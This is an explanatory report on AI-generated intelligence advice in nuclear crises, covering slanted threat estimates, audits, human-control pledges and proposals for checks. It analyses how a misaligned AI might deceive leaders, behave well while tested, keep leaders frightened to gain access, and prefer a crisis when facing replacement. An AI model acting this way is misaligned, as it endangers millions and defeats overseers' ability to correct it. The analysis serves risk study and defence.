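The most important assumption in the example is that nothing contradicts the reports. If the leader treated an uneventful month as evidence against an attack, with a ratio of 0.91, that evidence would cancel the month's report almost exactly. A belief that an attack is imminent ought to fade when none comes, as it eventually did among the KGB officers who ran Operation RYAN. The example is therefore more realistic for a belief that uneventful months are not evidence against, such as the belief that the rival would strike first in a serious crisis.

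### Why a small slant is hard to find

In 1961, American analysts corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles by counting launchers in photographs. Photographs can't show intentions, and historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders feared in 1983. If an estimate exaggerates a rival's hostility and no attack follows, officials can conclude that their readiness deterred one.

Counting outcomes would take too long to expose a slanted estimate. Suppose the true chance of attack in each serious crisis is 5 per cent and a slanted estimate puts it at 34 per cent. Three crises in a row would end without an attack 86 per cent of the time if the lower figure was right, and 29 per cent if the higher one was. Three peaceful crises would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 3, and few leaders face three nuclear crises.

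An inspector could check the wording of the reports instead. If honest analysts would describe half of all ambiguous events as threatening, and a slanted AI would do so 55 per cent of the time, the inspector would need about 780 descriptions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 65 years at one description a month.

An AI is easier to test this way than a human analyst, because an inspector can give it 780 old or invented events in an afternoon. But the inspector has to know that half is the right share, and nobody knows the right share when the question is what a rival intends. The inspector could partly solve this by describing the same events twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time, and comparing the answers. Some differences would be justified, since countries behave differently, and a model that detected the test might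 answer fairly until it was over. Still, the comparison takes little effort and could reveal a preference like the one for Russia in AuditBench.

The more traditional safeguard is to compare different agencies' estimates. But if the agencies all draft with the same model, their estimates will agree even when they are wrong, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

Suppose three agencies each report evidence that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is under way as if it is not. A leader who initially puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and believes the agencies worked independently, will multiply the odds by 8 and arrive at 30 per cent. If all three agencies only repeated the judgement of one AI model, the leader should have multiplied the odds by 2, which gives about 10 per cent.

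Using models from different companies would help, especially against a dishonest developer, but less so against planted text on the public web, which several companies might collect. Human reviewers could also lose their independence. An analyst who has read slanted drafts for five years may come to see their tone as normal and find an honest report complacent.

### Would a misaligned AI want a nuclear crisis?

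A misaligned AI that wanted more freedom than its users allowed might gain from a nuclear crisis, even if it had no interest in nuclear weapons. Officials working day and night on a confrontation have less time to check their software, and may give it more access because they need answers quickly. Washington and Beijing are also unlikely to agree on limits for AI while each fears an attack by the other. A war might weaken a government that was planning to shut the AI down, or destroy a competing system. If leaders came to depend on the AI to end the crisis, it would also have bargaining power.

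However, an AI with almost any long-term aim would be taking an enormous risk if it encouraged a war, because it depends on people and infrastructure to keep running. A nuclear war could destroy the power stations and spare parts that its data centres need and kill the staff who maintain them. A war over Taiwan would threaten factories that make many of the most advanced chips.

This is a strong argument against an AI wanting a war, but a weaker one against it wanting a crisis. Most of the AI's gains come from leaders' fear, so it might try to keep them frightened without letting them fight. That would be very dangerous even if it worked as planned. If the AI held a leader's estimate of the chance of attack at 50 per cent, any new evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 would push the estimate past the 60 per cent threshold. The AI could not control every radar fault or military exercise,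 and the models in Kenneth Payne's tournament often misjudged what their opponents would do next.

An AI might also have little to lose. Let q be its chance of getting what it wants if there is no crisis. Let w be the chance that a crisis turns into a nuclear war, which would end its hopes, and let s be its chance of success if the crisis stays short of war. A crisis looks better to the AI than calm when

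(1 − w) × s > q.

With invented values of w = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the left side is 0.35. An AI would then prefer calm if it expected to succeed anyway (q = 0.6), but would prefer the crisis if it expected its developer to replace it within weeks (q = 0.1). The danger might therefore be greatest when a developer was close to discovering the problem. The calculation also assumes that the AI cares about the future, but a system whose only aim was to produce alarming reports might ignore what happened afterwards.

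### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a more extreme question, whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. It does not assess how likely an AI is to try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team set out to test the claim that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

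The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic". Extinction is a poor measure of the danger in a crisis because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing it.

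The study also lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any method: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and a way to carry on without human support. Vermeer does not treat AI's dependence on human support as permanent. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. An AI that tried to start a nuclear war while it still needed human support would probably destroy itself.

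*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that RAND described three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision-making chain, an AI might take control without permission, or deception might convince leaders that a strike was necessary. The deception could be "hard", such as false technical data or signals, or "soft", such as messages about an adversary that gradually change what leaders believe, which is similar to slowly slanting estimates.

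An AI that persuaded a president to order a strike would not need access to the systems that control the weapons, because the president already has it. The Sociable concludes that AI would need decision-making powers, successful deception and access to those systems, but this combines routes that RAND listed separately.

Critics of the study focus on what happens if an AI takes control first. In a discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked. This was an argument for taking extinction seriously, but it also suggests that a patient AI would have little reason to gamble on a nuclear crisis. An AI that expected people to stop it soon would have less reason to wait.

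### The case that neither superintelligence nor intent is needed

Some specialists think this focus on an AI's motives is misplaced. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's systems could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. It would be enough for an AI to add to the ordinary weaknesses of human judgement, even if it never launched a weapon, recommended a strike or intended harm.

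One of these weaknesses is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin see it in the survey about a war with Iran, where the two nuclear strikes at first received similar support although one would kill twenty times as many people. When respondents compared the strikes, the numbing lessened and support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. People also focus on immediate goals, such as saving troops, and lose sight of remote consequences, such as ruined harvests.

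The participants in that survey had received explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information would not be enough to protect a leader. They imagine a military exercise in which an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack. AI makes such misreadings more likely because warnings and images can arrive faster than people can absorb them. Slovic and Lin want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure to act.

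Past cases support much of their argument. Nobody intended the false alarms of Operation RYAN, and the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo apparently had no aim beyond answering a question. A government that waited for proof of hostile AI before improving its checks would be ignoring the danger of unintended errors, which it has already experienced.

Intent still matters, partly because unintended errors that go in both directions tend to cancel out. If 12 of the 24 monthly reports had overstated the danger by a factor of 1.1 and the other 12 had understated it by the same factor, the leader would still have put the chance of attack at 5 per cent when the crisis began. Unintended errors can also share a direction, for example if a model has learned from too many texts about threats, and they would then build up as a deliberate slant does. But an unintended bias should show up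 in tests as readily as in use, and the developer has every reason to correct it. A model with a hidden aim might pass the tests, and a dishonest developer would not want to find the fault.

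## Rules on human control of nuclear weapons and whether they cover advice

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as their armed forces adopt AI. Most of these promises concern the order to launch. An AI that slants a threat estimate does harm well before that order, without being connected to a weapon.

A hypothetical AI assistant can serve as a test of each promise. It gives the president summaries of intelligence on a rival country and ranks the possible responses, but it can't send an order to anyone.

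| Commitment | Main words | Status | Would it restrict the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not binding | No |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Statement of policy that does not mention AI | Perhaps |
| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" | Law, but only as a statement of policy | No |
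| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Not binding, and no nuclear-weapon state voted for it | Only inside a nuclear command system |

### What governments have promised

Biden and Xi made the best-known promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control when they met in Peru in November 2024. A president who orders a strike himself after reading an AI assistant's summary has kept that promise. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but thinks it overshadows a harder problem: AI may give leaders false confidence in their information. He also notes that the White House's 2025 AI plan did not address further talks with China.

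The 2022 paper comes closest to covering advice, because in it the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as executing it. But a person is still involved when an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, and people were involved throughout the 2026 near miss with the Chinese ship. According to Shanahan, the State Department put the paper's wording in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly attributed the policy only to Britain and France, so it is unclear whether the United States still holds to it.

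Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that show an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards apply once the president has decided, whereas an AI assistant would affect the evidence the president sees beforehand.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed, describes the danger better. Its preamble expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading AI outputs. But it calls for human control only over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also calls on nuclear states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The assistant would need human oversight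 if it ran inside one of these systems, but the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo apparently ran outside them.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea had opposed it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A 2026 commentary from Singapore's RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, notes that every nuclear-weapon state voted against the resolution or abstained.

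These votes do not prove that any government wants AI to launch missiles. The resolution also calls eliminating nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a claim that countries relying on nuclear deterrence would be reluctant to endorse. The United States had a broader objection to a companion resolution on military AI, fearing a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

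Diplomacy in 2026 added little. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, at a conference on a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, its 75 parties called for human control and listed early-warning systems among their concerns. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

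The General Assembly's resolution cites no declaration by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Countries that have taken a position use different terms. SIPRI (2026) finds a lack of official clarity in China, India and the United States, and compares where each may apply "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control". Until governments define these terms, it will be hard to tell whether any of them has broken a promise.

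### How a leader can control the order but not the information

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret huge amounts of data (Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). This use of AI is compatible with the Biden–Xi promise because a person still makes the decision.

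A leader has formal control if nobody launches a weapon until he orders it. But software could supply every estimate he weighs in the threshold model, and he would still give the order freely even if every estimate was wrong.

An exercise could measure how much control people really keep. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same original reports, with an alarming AI summary for one group and a reassuring one for the other. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second recommended a higher alert, the choice of summary would have changed the share recommending it by 60 percentage points, even though every officer made the decision personally.

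The Nuclear Threat Initiative is an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that AI may speed up a crisis so much that leaders have to rely on it to keep up. The organisation therefore considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

Leaders have always depended on information they could not check. Kennedy could not interpret the photographs of Cuba himself, but he still controlled American nuclear weapons, and he could question his advisers, who disagreed with one another. Leaders could not follow a rule that required them to understand everything for themselves. A more realistic aim is to give them at least one source of advice that does not depend on the same software as the rest.

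### Proposals for checking AI advice

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. In these periodic reviews, independent experts look for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without permission. Past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that tests would show whether they worked, but these assumptions may not hold for AI.

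Such reviewers could trace a paragraph in the president's briefing back to its sources. They might discover an AI that nobody had listed or a database that an enemy could alter, but they could easily miss a misaligned AI that behaved well during the review. The main drawback may be reduced secrecy, because outsiders would need access to some of a country's most sensitive systems. The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, long before language models, so it offers little evidence about whether reviewers would find misleading AI.

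The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers policy options that came out of a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, though the participants did not necessarily endorse them. One option is to give each decision-support tool a narrow job, with "firebreaks" that stop staff from moving it to a more sensitive job without new tests and permission. If an agency had approved a program to sort satellite images, for example, an officer could not start using it to predict a rival's intentions. Firebreaks would cause some delay, but they would prevent errors that arise when people use a tool for work it was never tested on. They would not help if the tool's approved job was to write threat estimates.

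The Federation also wants the government to test people and AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and deliberate manipulation. These tests could reveal automation bias, and training with simulated failures might reduce it. The experiment with West Point cadets shows that such tests are possible, but identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging an enemy's intentions. Realistic tests would require experienced officers' time and secret material.

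In a paper for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment proposed expanding the American programme that vets people who work with nuclear weapons. He cited reports that conversations with AI had changed some users' behaviour. Vetting might identify an officer whose judgement AI had impaired, but the programme does not cover the president.

Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI in intelligence would be much less burdensome. Readers would still have to find any mistakes themselves, and if AI eventually helps to write nearly every report, a general label will no longer help them decide which reports to doubt. A better label would list the claims that came from AI and link each to its original source.

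Labeling advice as AI-generated may also reduce its influence less than supporters of labels hope. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI, although intelligence officers might respond differently.

Independent human assessment would catch more. An analyst would read the original evidence and write an estimate before seeing the AI's version. A large difference between the two could expose an accidental error, tampering with the model or a misaligned AI. The comparison would not expose false evidence an enemy had planted in the original sources, because the analyst would read that too.

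Checking AI-assisted reports against the evidence takes analysts' time. Suppose an agency issues 200 such reports a week, and an independent reading of the evidence takes two hours per report. Checking them all would take 400 hours, the work of ten full-time analysts. One analyst could check a random tenth, but would miss, on average, nine out of ten isolated falsehoods. The sample would be more useful for detecting a slant that ran through all the reports, because the sampled reports would have it too.

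A president with ten minutes to decide can't wait for a second estimate, so analysts would have to assess a rival's intentions before a crisis and keep that assessment up to date. Someone must also make sure the president sees it. The Energy Department was right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but its analysis had little influence.

Pogrebna and Paul tried a weaker safeguard in their workshop on nuclear decisions. Each group went through the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-generated misinformation, faked recordings and cyberattacks. In the third, software also warned participants where bias might affect their decisions, without recommending what to do. Because the warnings always came last, any improvement in that round could have come from practice.

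Governments could also use separate models that do not see each other's outputs. This would help against an error or hidden aim in one model, and against an attacker who had tampered with only one. The benefit depends on how often the models fail together. If each of two models wrongly predicted an attack in 2 per cent of cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.02). But if a quarter of each model's errors came from a shared cause, such as the same false web page, both would be wrong in about 0.52 per cent of cases, 13 times as often.

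Requiring both models to agree before anyone raised an alarm would also cause more real attacks to be missed. If each model missed 2 per cent of real attacks independently, the pair would fail to agree on a warning in about 4 per cent of them. It would be safer to have people examine the evidence whenever the models disagreed. The government would have to pay for two systems, secure them both and employ people to resolve the disagreements. There appears to be no public test of this arrangement, or of independent human assessment, in a simulated nuclear crisis.

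None of these checks requires a treaty. Another country could hardly verify a promise about AI advice without inspecting secret intelligence software. But a government that checks its own AI protects its leader from false information, even if its rivals don't check theirs.

### Too few people to do the checking

The Pentagon may lack the staff for this work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, as Oliverio reported. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by then, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. However, the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the policy themselves, which reduces the office's workload.

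Coordination between the services was also poor. The council responsible for it had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to define the council's duties, decide how often it should meet and address the staff shortage.

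The audit covered military AI in general and did not assess nuclear decisions. But the shortage could affect nuclear decisions too, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes "objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI models. Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly missed a hidden loyalty, which shows how hard it is to test for objectivity, and a rule against slanted models will achieve little without enough skilled people to enforce it.

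### The case against strict limits

A ban on AI advice would also remove a possible defence against human error. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could prevent false alarms. By 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Such a check might have helped Stanislav Petrov in 1983, when sunlight caused his warning system to report American missiles.

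AI could also save time. If it assessed a warning in one minute instead of four, a president with ten minutes to decide would have thirteen. That would be a benefit, provided that commanders did not respond by demanding an earlier decision. One participant in the Federation's meeting pointed out that slow responses can prevent escalation because they leave time for diplomacy. Rules for AI in a crisis should therefore give the leader any time that AI saves.

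Shanahan thinks it could be calamitous either to trust machines too much or to dismiss what they contribute. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, accepts that AI could identify threats more accurately, but warns that governments would then have to understand the behaviour of complex software as well as the intentions of other states (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

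These benefits are most convincing for questions about physical objects, because engineers can test missile-detection software against recorded launches. But Agahi warns that AI may correctly detect a launch without understanding the political situation that explains it. Governments could therefore let thoroughly tested AI help check sensors, but require an independent human estimate alongside any AI judgement of an enemy's intentions.
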